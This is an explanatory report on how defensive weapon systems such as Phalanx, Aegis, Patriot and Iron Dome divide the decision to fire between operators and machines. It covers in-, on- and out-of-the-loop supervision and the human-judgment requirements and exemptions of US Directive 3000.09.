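# Human release authority in defensive weapon systems: on-the-loop supervision, hard constraints and machine speed

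## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "release authority" mean?

Air and missile defences detect incoming missiles, rockets, shells, aircraft or drones and try to destroy them before they arrive. A typical system combines a radar, a computer and either a fast-firing gun or a launcher for interceptor missiles. Most of its targets are materiel, meaning equipment rather than people, although an aircraft may have a crew and wreckage can fall on people below. Incoming weapons often arrive too quickly for operators to discuss a response. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning fully autonomous weapons, described the human role in such defences, where there was one, as accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds.

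Release authority is the recognised power to decide that a weapon may fire. It belongs to a named person or post, such as a ship's captain or the officer in charge of a missile battery. Public debate about this power mostly uses three phrases: human *in*, *on* or *out of* the loop. These phrases are convenient but much less precise than they sound.

### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement begins when a sensor detects something new. The system then tracks it, joining successive detections into a path with a speed, a height and a likely point of impact. The next step is to identify the object, which could be an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a flock of birds. The threat is then assessed. A rocket on course for an empty field may not warrant an interceptor, and a missile heading for an ammunition store should probably be intercepted before one that isn't. The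 system or its crew assigns a weapon that can reach the target in time. Authorisation follows, and then the weapon fires. It may still be possible to abort after that, by ceasing fire with a gun or by ordering an interceptor to destroy itself if it has that function. Otherwise the crew assesses whether the target is gone and whether to fire again.

People decide much of this long before any missile appears. Under *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for countering air and missile threats, planners match weapons to threats, set how many interceptors to fire at each target and decide what changes when stocks run low. The doctrine also advises them to position weapons for "shoot-look-shoot" where possible, which means firing, checking the result and firing again only if necessary. This saves interceptors but requires an earlier first shot.

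One common military shorthand for the sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood (2026) use it in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* to argue that the term "autonomous" should be applied to specific functions of a weapon instead of the whole weapon. They are much less worried about a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than about one that finds the target itself. The US Navy's description of its Phalanx ship-defence gun, which Human Rights Watch quotes, has a similar list: search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment. Neither list includes authorisation as a separate step. Authorisation can be a person pressing a button or a condition in software being met, and the two look the same to somebody watching the launcher.

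### The loop, and what happens when nobody acts

The "loop" is a model of decision-making by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel: observe, orient, decide, act, and repeat. The Air Force's 2009 *UAS Flight Plan*, a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that computers would shorten this loop to microseconds or less, and that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than "in the loop". Three years later, *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons into three categories: human in the loop, on the loop, and out of the loop.

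The cleanest way to tell them apart is to ask what the weapon does if the person does nothing.

- **Human in the loop.** The system cannot engage a target until a person approves that target or that specific group of targets. If nobody acts, it holds fire.
- **Human on the loop.** The system can select and engage targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If nobody acts, it fires.
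- **Human out of the loop.** The system selects and engages targets after activation, and no person can intervene in time. It fires whether or not anybody tries to act.

In an example with invented numbers, the radar detects an incoming missile 30 seconds before impact. The system needs 8 seconds to track, identify and rank the missile and assign an interceptor. An interceptor launched more than 18 seconds after detection arrives too late. The flight to the target takes 5 seconds and checking the result takes 1, so a crew that wants a second shot has to launch the first within 12 seconds of detection.

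With a person in the loop, the screen shows a proposed engagement at second 8 and the launcher waits for the operator's approval. The operator has 4 seconds to give it, or 10 if the crew gives up the second shot. With a person on the loop, the screen shows the same proposal at second 8, but the launcher fires at second 12 unless the supervisor stops it. With nobody in or on the loop, the launcher fires at second 8, and the last human decision was to switch the system on.

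| | Last chance for a person to decide | Nobody acts, and it is a missile | Nobody acts, and it is a friendly aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Approve by second 12 (18 without a second shot) | No launch; impact at second 30 | No launch |
| On the loop | Veto by second 12 | Launch at second 12 | Launch at second 12 |
| Out of the loop | Before activation | Launch at second 8 | Launch at second 8 |

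The choice between "in the loop" and "on the loop" partly determines which mistake an absent or overloaded person will cause. Someone in the loop can lose the ship by failing to approve a shot, while someone on the loop can let the system kill a friendly pilot by failing to stop one.

The table also shows that effective supervision depends on timing. The veto window is the time between the moment a supervisor can see an intended engagement and the last moment at which it can be stopped. Here it lasts 4 seconds, because the launcher is set to wait until second 12. If the launcher fires at second 8 instead, the window closes and the system is out of the loop, however its manual describes it. (A self-destruct command could reopen the window for most of the interceptor's flight.) Human Rights Watch cites Peter Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, for the estimate that the operator of one land-based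 gun system has half a second to override it. For this reason, the organisation counts a weapon with very limited human supervision as fully autonomous.

In a saturation attack, more threats arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. Ten missiles arriving together would leave the supervisor in this example 0.4 seconds for each. The supervisor could instead approve them as a group, which still counts as "in the loop" if the group is specific, but how specific it must be is an open question. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, which raises the question of whether it may hunt them one at a time. An air-defence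 crew faces the same question if it approves fire on a raid of ten drones and an eleventh track appears.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

A stop button at a console gives a person the technical ability to intervene, but release authority comes from the chain of command. U.S. Army doctrine places control of air-defence fire under the joint force commander's directives and under authorities that commanders delegate. A technician may therefore be able to fire a weapon without having the right to do so, and a general who has the right to forbid a shot may lack a working radio link to the battery.

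The same Army doctrine distinguishes positive from procedural control. Roughly, under positive control, somebody with a live picture directs the action, and under procedural control, units follow rules agreed beforehand. A commander who uses procedural control has still exercised authority, but earlier. Defenders of supervised automatic fire can fairly argue that a person likewise released the weapon by switching it on under stated conditions. The loop labels do not settle whether a decision about missiles in general is good enough for the particular object now on the radar.

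Responsibility after an engagement is a separate matter, because a legislature or court can assign it to somebody who had no practical way of stopping the shot. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schiff introduced in June and that is not law, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much artificial intelligence contributed to it. It would also require this commander to exercise ultimate control over the use of force, which is meant to keep responsibility and control with the same person. In practice, they can fall to different people. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, suggests that whoever chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but concedes that this can look unfair when the machine does something nobody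 predicted. Human Rights Watch went further and argued that holding the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unjust, though neither argument does much to establish who could have stopped the shot.

### Rules of engagement and weapons control orders

Rules of engagement limit release authority. They are orders that state when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. In US joint doctrine, the area air defence plan, which governs the defence of a whole theatre, sets out decision-making authority based on these rules.

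Air defenders also work under a shorter set of orders that a commander can change as the situation changes. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* lists the three NATO terms. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only when it is under attack or formally ordered to fire. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at targets it has confirmed as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

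A battery may fire at an unidentified track under weapons free but not under weapons tight. These orders set the default for missing identification, while the loop terms set the default for when the operator does nothing, and the two are easy to confuse. A battery can be weapons free with a person in the loop, so it may shoot at unidentified aircraft, but an operator must approve each shot. It can also be weapons tight with a person on the loop, so it fires by itself, but only at tracks that meet the test for hostile. The dangerous combination for a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is weapons free with a person on the loop, because the battery can fire without identifying the aircraft unless the supervisor intervenes.

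Even *hold* leaves a unit some authority to fire. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, but it may or may not extend to defending others. The U.S. Army training text *Perform Active Air Defense Measures* similarly allows soldiers to shoot at an aircraft that is attacking their unit, but at any other aircraft only on the command of the next higher authority.

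### Hard constraints and configurable settings

A hard constraint is a limit that users cannot remove during operation and that only an outside authority can change. A configurable setting is a limit that an operator or commander can change during operation, for example by switching from manual to automatic fire. Weapons control orders are configurable settings by design.

The U.S. Air Force's 2009 *Flight Plan* proposed that, if political and military leaders decided to allow some autonomy, commanders should be able to adjust its level by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, as they already did with rules of engagement for their personnel. People monitoring the operation should be able to change the level instantly. On this view, the commander also decides whether a person must approve each shot.

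The Senate bill takes the opposite approach, but less uniformly than its title suggests. It would require systems to have limits on their targets, area and time of operation, which they could not widen without explicit human authorisation. The designated commander could still authorise new targets after reviewing them. A stricter clause would bar an unmanned weapon that loses communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected, and it names no commander who may lift this ban.

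It therefore helps to specify both for whom a limit is hard and at what level. A limit can be set in law, orders or engineering, and it can be firm at one level and loose at another. *Losing Humanity* reported that South Korea's border sentry gun could not fire without a human command, but also cited an engineering journal's report that the gun had an automatic mode. If both reports were right, operating practice required a human command, but the machine had a setting that let it fire without one. Conversely, a builder might wire the firing circuit through a physical key so that the weapon cannot fire unless someone holds the key, even though no law requires it and the next model might omit it.

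### Why the labels mislead

A weapon's category can change with how it is used, even if its hardware stays the same. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself and which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. The Altius is therefore a human-on-the-loop weapon if classified by its capability, but not if classified by its reported use.

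Sometimes "on the loop" describes how a person supervises flying rather than firing. An Air Force colonel told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had to take the man out of the loop and put him on it, meaning that one pilot would oversee a fleet of small drones that largely fly themselves. A human would still decide on airstrikes.

Sources also classify the same systems differently. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's term *semi-autonomous*, while *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for "on the loop". *Warfare* also describes a rifle that will not operate until a human selects the target as on the loop, although the do-nothing test would put it in the loop. It classifies Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop because humans react so much more slowly than the machine. *Losing Humanity* says an Iron Dome operator must decide almost immediately whether to give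 the command to fire. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about whether a person with very little time counts as being in control. Official US usage does not settle the question. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

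The most consequential disagreement is over whether a supervised weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon counts it as autonomous, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the US policy. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and find it among states, the Red Cross and campaigners, but they consider it too broad for most purposes because it includes missile interceptors that have been in service for decades. A treaty against "autonomous weapons" that used the standard definition would cover those interceptors unless it exempted them. If "autonomous" meant only that no person can step in, the treaty might not cover them, provided that their supervisors actually have time to use the veto.

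## How do existing defences divide the decision to fire between operator and machine?

Several of the best-known missile defences can run with a person either in the loop or on the loop. The crew selects a mode, which determines whether the weapon waits for approval before firing. It therefore matters which modes a system has, who may switch between them, and how anyone can stop a shot already under way.

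### Phalanx: one gun, two modes

The U.S. Navy's Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, which ships carry to shoot down missiles that get past their other defences. It can fire by itself or on manual command, at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* (close-in weapon system). A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, also lists an automatic and a manual mode for use against aircraft and missiles.

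In automatic mode, the gun's computer selects the threatening target, opens fire and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. In manual mode, the computer still searches for, tracks and evaluates the threat, but it then displays a recommendation and the operator has to fire the gun. The two modes differ less than their names suggest, because the manual operator mostly accepts or ignores a recommendation the computer has already produced.

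The crew can operate the Phalanx gun from a local panel or from a remote one in the ship's combat information centre, where the watch team follows radar tracks and controls weapons. The operator can break off an engagement with a manual override, which stops the gun firing but does not affect shells already in the air.

The default also depends on the type of target. A later version of Phalanx added an infrared camera for small boats and slow or hovering aircraft. The Navy describes this part of the system as "man-in-the-loop", while the gun can engage missiles and faster aircraft automatically. This seems sensible, because a small boat is much more likely to be civilian than something flying very fast and low towards a warship. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), the manufacturer's sales brochure, blurs the difference by listing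 boats and helicopters among the targets and then advertising "completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment. This is a vendor's claim about the gun's capabilities, and is little evidence of how crews use it.

Deciding to fire and firing are also separate jobs within the crew. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, modelled the eleven-person air-defence team on a US cruiser after interviewing five experienced practitioners. In their model, a missile systems supervisor fires both the ship's missiles and its close-in gun, but only under orders. A more senior watch officer, the force tactical action officer, makes the major decisions about what a radar contact is and whether to release weapons. In automatic mode, the gun can fire without the supervisor pressing the trigger, but someone in this chain must first have put it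 in that mode.

Some ships also have the Ship Self-Defense System, which merges data from several sensors and assigns weapons to threats. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the same choice for the whole ship. The system either shows operators a recommended engagement or, in automatic mode, reacts by itself. Its reactions include firing weapons, jamming the missile's radar and launching a decoy. A crew could reasonably want jamming and decoys to be automatic but still want to approve the firing of weapons.

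The Navy has also adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, according to Kunstmann's Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), which describes such weapons as built to respond faster than humans can. The land version uses the same gun, but the argument for automatic fire is weaker there because a base may have its own helicopters overhead and a town beyond the fence, so its crew has more to check before firing than the crew of a ship alone at sea.

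### Aegis: conditions written in advance

Aegis is the combat system that links the radar, computers and weapons of US cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), another Navy article, describes a larger role for operators, who select a weapon after the computers merge sensor data into tracks. The system then calculates when and where to intercept. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the crew decides how much Aegis does automatically.

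The fullest account is in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons for which the author visited the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia. Aegis has four settings for engagements:

- In *manual*, people engage each radar track directly.
- In *Semi-Auto*, the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person makes the final decision.
- In *Auto SM*, the computer does more of the work, but a person must still take a positive action before anything fires.
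- In *Auto-Special*, the system fires by itself at any track that meets its conditions, and a person can intervene to stop it.

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a person in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the person on the loop.

The last three settings work through stored rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Each doctrine statement describes a kind of track and how Aegis should treat it. A captain could use Auto SM for aircraft and, at the same time, Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes the same function when it refers to crews inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

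In an invented example, a statement sets Aegis to fire automatically at any track that is within 15 nautical miles, closing on the ship, faster than 450 knots, below 500 feet, on a bearing between 030 and 120 degrees, and not answering the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer. Four tracks then appear inside 15 miles, all of them closing.

| Track | Condition it fails | Result if nobody acts |
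| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile at 100 feet and 550 knots, bearing 070 | None | Aegis fires |
| Airliner at 31,000 feet, bearing 070 | Altitude | Aegis holds fire |
| Identical missile, bearing 200 | Bearing | Aegis holds fire and the missile keeps coming |
| Friendly jet at 400 feet and 500 knots, bearing 090, broken transponder | None | Aegis fires |

Every condition that protects the airliner could also let a missile through. The crew could drop the bearing condition to catch the third track, but Aegis would then also fire at friendly jets with broken transponders, whatever direction they came from. No setting separates the first track from the fourth by much, because these measurements are nearly the same for both.

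The conditions also have to be things the ship can measure. *Combat System Effectiveness Modeling to Support the Development of Anti-Air Warfare Tactics* (Hyer, Johnston and Roe, 1995) makes this point about doctrine in general, and mentions range, speed towards the ship and intended direction as possible grounds for an engagement decision. The list covers a pilot's intentions only as far as they can be guessed from the flight path. Aegis applies the captain's conditions to its track of an object, and the track may be wrong. Moving waves can look like moving targets, a calm sea can produce a mirror image of a low-flying missile, and an enemy may use decoys.

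### Who writes the conditions, and who can stop the shot?

According to Scharre, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted personnel starts writing doctrine months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and the expected missions. The captain approves it. Doctrine statements for ordinary conditions assume the crew will have time to examine each threat. A separate package covers saturation attacks. Once the crew has tested how its statements overlap, they can activate the package by pushing one button.

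Only the captain may activate doctrine or delegate that decision to the tactical action officer on watch, and the delegation must be in writing as part of official orders. Captain Pete Galluch, who then commanded the school, told Scharre that he would never sail with doctrine active unless he expected a fight. He said he wanted it available because a watch of ten or twelve people can handle one or two missiles manually, but may miss something if it is also directing fighters, fighting off small boats and launching a helicopter.

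The Fire Inhibit Switch is a physical key that can block all launches, whatever doctrine the software is running. While the key is at red or out of its socket, no voltage reaches the weapons. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew activates its doctrine with the key at red and watches whether ordinary traffic would have triggered a launch. This tests the doctrine well for airliners and fishing boats, but much less well for the wartime mixture of friendly, hostile and civilian traffic, which the crew can't rehearse in peacetime.

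Galluch's team showed Scharre all four settings in a simulator. A manual launch took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. For Auto-Special, the crew activated the doctrine but left the key at red until a track appeared and Galluch ordered the officer to turn it. The missiles launched within a few seconds, and the officer immediately turned the key back. In a final run, the crew let Aegis fire and then pressed another button to destroy that missile in flight.

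The crew can stop an engagement at several points. The captain can leave the doctrine inactive, the officer with the key can prevent a launch, and the crew can abort a missile after launch if it notices a mistake before the intercept.

### Is a written condition a decision about each target?

Galluch thought that a human still consciously decides to fire under Auto-Special, and there is a good case for this. The captain, who knows the ship, the region and the expected threats, approves particular conditions and chooses when to activate them. Scharre contrasts this with the Patriot batteries of 2003, whose operators could choose among a handful of modes but had no part in writing the underlying rules, which designers had written years earlier. He thinks Aegis reflects the decisions of the people who fight with it, while Patriot largely replaced its operators' decisions.

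I think this shows that Auto-Special carries out a human decision, but the captain has approved a description rather than each target. In the invented example, the friendly jet fitted that description, but nobody decided to fire at it, and the captain would have been horrified by the suggestion.

The Israeli Harpy, a weapon from outside air defence, is a drone that can circle over an area for up to nine hours, compare radar signals with a stored library of enemy radars and attack a match, according to CSIS. Its manufacturer calls it autonomous. If approving a target description counted as deciding about every object that fits it, whoever launched the Harpy would also have decided to attack a radar that somebody switched on eight hours later. Few people would accept this, and almost every weapon would then count as having a human in the loop. Aegis gives its captain tighter conditions and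 a crew that can intervene. These are real advantages, but they improve human supervision and do not amount to a human decision about each target.

*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, argues that a commander who sets an autonomous system to weapons free is just as responsible for the results as if people were operating the interceptors. That may be the right rule for assigning blame, but it doesn't settle who decided to fire, since a human crew can still look at a particular track and decline to shoot, even under weapons free.

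Whether people approve individual targets on an Aegis ship depends on how the crew handles the key as well as which doctrine is active. In Galluch's demonstration, only one track was on the screen when the officer turned the key to green, so turning it amounted to approving that target. By the do-nothing test, the officer was in the loop, because Aegis would have held fire if the officer had done nothing. In a saturation attack, the crew would presumably leave the key at green, and Aegis would then fire at whatever met the conditions. The software setting is Auto-Special in both cases.

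Deciding on each target separately is also not always safer. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 on their captain's order, and Scharre argues that the ship would have held fire under well-written doctrine.

### Patriot, Iron Dome and armoured vehicles

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that Patriot, the U.S. Army's air and missile defence system, can select and engage targets by itself under defined conditions. It puts Phalanx and Aegis in the same class. In the 2003 version of Patriot that Scharre describes, the computer classified tracks under its built-in rules, and the crew's main influence was choosing the mode.

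The two services also gave the decision to people with very different levels of experience. Galluch had served for eighteen years, including on three earlier Aegis ships, when he took command of a destroyer. The officer who decided to fire in the first of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. Scharre's comparison is probably a little generous to the Navy, since he saw Aegis in a simulator under the man in charge of teaching it and knew Patriot mainly through the investigation of its failures, but this doesn't affect the difference in who held the authority.

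Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, is harder to classify, as the disagreement between *Warfare* and Human Rights Watch showed. Its radar finds and follows the rocket, and its computer uses the rocket's path to judge whether it is worth intercepting. Most of the computer's work is ruling out rockets that will land on open ground. Even if an operator gives the command to fire, a person who only approves proposed launches can refuse one but has no say over a rocket that the computer has wrongly ruled out.

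Active protection systems for armoured vehicles leave even less room for approval. Israel's Trophy uses radar to detect an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile and fires a burst of projectiles at it just before it hits. A rocket fired from a hundred metres away arrives in under a second, so the crew can't assess it before the system fires. The crew's meaningful decision is whether to arm the system, for instance when its own infantry is walking beside the vehicle. Switching the system off protects those soldiers from later bursts but can't stop one already under way. In the terms used here, the system is out of the loop once armed, although it targets materiel and fires only at things about to hit the vehicle.

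### Drones, and conditions that depend on machine learning

The same choice of modes applies to defences against drones, and some of the people responsible for them have misunderstood what policy allows. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement. CSIS replied that no such requirement existed, and that the policy expressly exempted the kind of system he was discussing from senior review. A statement that "an operator always approves" may therefore reflect only what the speaker believes the rules require.

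The Navy publicly describes using AI in this role for detection. Watermolen reported in June 2025 that machine learning now speeds up radar processing on Aegis and filters out background noise, which helps against cheap drones that are unpredictable and hard to target. Operators still select the weapon, according to the article. The claim about machine learning comes from the Navy centre that helps develop and certify Aegis, and the article gives no error rates.

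Using AI only for detection still affects the decision to fire. Suppose a doctrine statement authorises automatic fire at drones, and the system uses a trained classifier to identify them. The condition the captain approved is then only as precise as the classifier. CSIS notes that developers update such models by training them on new data, and asks whether each retraining should trigger a new official review. The same question applies to pre-authorisation aboard ship, because a captain who approved the statement in March may be authorising fire at a somewhat different set of objects after an update in June, even though nobody has edited the statement. If the condition is instead a fixed limit such as "below 500 feet", the crew can read what it has approved.

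### Why blocking traffic is not like firing a missile

Some kinds of automated cyber defence, but not all, are a precedent for letting machines act first. Attacks on computer networks can unfold in milliseconds, and a firewall would be useless if it had to wait for approval before blocking each connection.

A firewall that drops suspicious traffic acts on its owner's network. It can do serious damage, for example by cutting off a hospital's own staff, but much of the harm falls on the owner, and an administrator can usually restore the connection. The closest equivalent on a warship is the automatic decoy. A program that enters and disables the server used in an attack acts on somebody else's machine. That machine may belong to an innocent company and have been hijacked by the attacker. Disabling it would then be the same kind of mistake as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

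Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that, within limits set by a state, selects its own targets and chooses its own actions against them without a person approving each engagement. These actions are to exploit, persist, steal data, disrupt or destroy, and do not include blocking a connection at one's own gateway.

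Their scoring scheme for human control, whose weights they describe as illustrative, also helps explain the difference. A system scores well if a designated operator can abort it at any moment and if its action becomes visible long before it becomes irreversible. A firewall rule generally scores well on both. Malicious software that spreads by itself scores badly, since its author may be unable to reach the copies. Nayak and colleagues cite an estimate that NotPetya, an attack of this kind in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. Successful automatic blocking is therefore decent evidence for automating decoys and jamming, but weak evidence for automating anything that destroys what it hits.

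### Modes and defaults compared

| System | Mode | What the person does | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx | Manual | Fires after the computer's recommendation | Holds fire |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Supervises and can override | Fires |
| Ship Self-Defense System | Recommendation | Acts on the proposed engagement | Holds fire |
| Ship Self-Defense System | Automatic | Selects the mode beforehand | Fires, jams or launches decoys |
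| Aegis | Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM | Decides on each engagement | Holds fire |
| Aegis | Auto-Special, key at red | Turns the key to permit launch | Holds fire |
| Aegis | Auto-Special, key at green | Supervises; can turn the key back or abort the missile | Fires on tracks that meet the conditions |
| Patriot (2003) | A handful of modes with built-in rules | Chooses the mode | Depends on the mode |
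| Iron Dome | Accounts differ | Gives the command to fire, or has too little time to matter | Holds fire on one account, fires on the other |
| Vehicle active protection | Armed | Decides beforehand whether to arm it | Fires |
| Firewall on one's own network | Automatic blocking | Sets rules and can reverse a block | Blocks the traffic |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | Active | Authorises the deployment | Acts on other people's machines |

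## Does United States policy require a human to release a weapon?

United States policy does not require a human to release a conventional weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop" or require a person to approve each target. Horowitz (2025), a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. He notes one exception elsewhere in US policy, a 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear weapons.

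The directive does not define "appropriate". Horowitz takes human judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. His example is a future air-to-air missile fired where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target using image-recognition software. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz counts human judgment at two levels, the commander's and the operator's, although the missile is an out-of-the-loop weapon in the terms used above.

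On this reading, a responsible person has to decide to use the weapon, but nobody has to decide on the particular object it hits. This standard seems to rule out very little. Horowitz makes it somewhat more specific by varying it with the setting. He thinks an autonomous tank would probably need much more human oversight and a narrower mission than a missile searching for aircraft, because a tank encounters many more kinds of objects and situations. But this is his rule of thumb, and the directive doesn't specify how much oversight each setting requires.

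### Three definitions

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An **autonomous weapon system**, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails.
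- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous however closely its crew is watching.

A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets or a model of tank or aircraft does not qualify. Under US policy, therefore, a captain who approves a written description has generally not selected everything that fits it. The stored conditions that let an Aegis ship fire automatically describe a class of tracks, so a ship firing under them is using an autonomous weapon. An operator who approves fire on one raid of ten drones has probably selected a specific group. If an eleventh drone appears, the definition gives no test for whether it belongs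 to the same raid.

The semi-autonomous category is looser than "in the loop" suggests. It includes homing missiles that find their target only after launch, as long as crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. A badly aimed missile may still home in on another target. The category also covers weapons that find, identify and rank potential targets for an operator, who formally selects each target even when accepting every suggestion.

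The original 2012 text, which CSIS quotes, referred to "human operators" and "human-supervised" weapons. The 2023 version drops "human" from these definitions. The change probably doesn't reduce the human role, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon?

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials at two stages, unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military puts it into operational use, the weapon needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

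In the first review, the officials check seven things, including whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, whether the weapon will keep its engagements within the intended time and area, and whether the design and plan for its use account for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need to see a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. The officials make seven further checks before fielding, when the developers must have demonstrated what they earlier planned. For example, crews must be able to understand the controls, and programmers must be able to correct unintended behaviour quickly.

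A weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for this purpose. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the review by adding a manual setting, even if the service promises that crews will normally use it.

CSIS called the 2012 version of the review process incredibly rigorous, while Horowitz describes the current reviews as a simple checklist based on existing rules. Both may be right, since any competent weapons programme should be able to show most of the items, but getting the signatures of three very senior officials is harder.

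There is little public evidence of how the process works in practice. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full review before the 2023 rewrite. CSIS took this as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour. It could equally mean that the exemptions covered most of what the services wanted, or that developers wrongly believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, which makes later practice harder to judge.

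The review does not cover research, experiments or early prototypes because it starts after those stages. Horowitz writes that nothing in the directive regulates these activities, which is slightly too strong, since the directive also applies to design and testing. The directive's definition of fielding also includes prototypes that the military puts into operational use, so a counter-drone prototype that a base uses to defend itself counts as fielded.

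### The exemption for defensive weapons

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets in local defence of crewed platforms or staffed installations, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed vehicles or vessels without a crew;
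- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

Most of the defences described in the previous section fit the exemption for crewed platforms and staffed installations. Horowitz confirms that Phalanx needs no senior review. The exemption also covers networked defence, in which a launcher in one place may protect a base in another.

The exemption is fairly narrow in other respects. A hypothetical gun that fires automatically at drones attacking an airbase while a supervisor watches would need no senior review. The exemption would not apply if the gun fired automatically at people climbing the fence, because people are not materiel. A version that sent armed drones to destroy launch trucks 40 miles away would probably also need the review, because it would no longer be intercepting an attack in local defence. A version that gave its supervisor no useful chance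 to intervene would probably need it too.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. As worded, it would let a robotic boat with nobody aboard to protect defend itself automatically, even if an operator had plenty of time to approve each shot. The usual argument for automatic defense, that humans are too slow to respond, doesn't justify that.

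Horowitz defends the exemptions by arguing that automatic defences of ships and bases have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. This argument is good for Phalanx but weaker for a new defence that recognises drones using machine learning, which has no comparable record. Yet the exemption depends on the weapon's purpose and supervision, and does not distinguish old technology from new.

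The 2023 text partly answers CSIS's question about retrained machine-learning models. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the approval. An exempt weapon has no such approval, so this rule does not apply to it. Its owners must test the changes, but they need not tell the three senior officials as long as the weapon's use stays within the exemption.

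Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including appropriate human judgment, testing and a legal review. Acquisition rules must also require officials to document why the exemption applies, both before formal development and before fielding.

The directive bars commanders in the field from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside paragraph 1.2.d without specific approval. A ship's captain may therefore switch a gun to automatic against missiles, if the rules of engagement allow it, but has no authority to use the same mode against a crowd. In this report's terms, the choice between manual and automatic fire is a configurable setting, while the limit on what automatic fire may be used against is closer to a hard constraint. That limit exists only in policy, and the gun may be physically able to fire automatically at either target.

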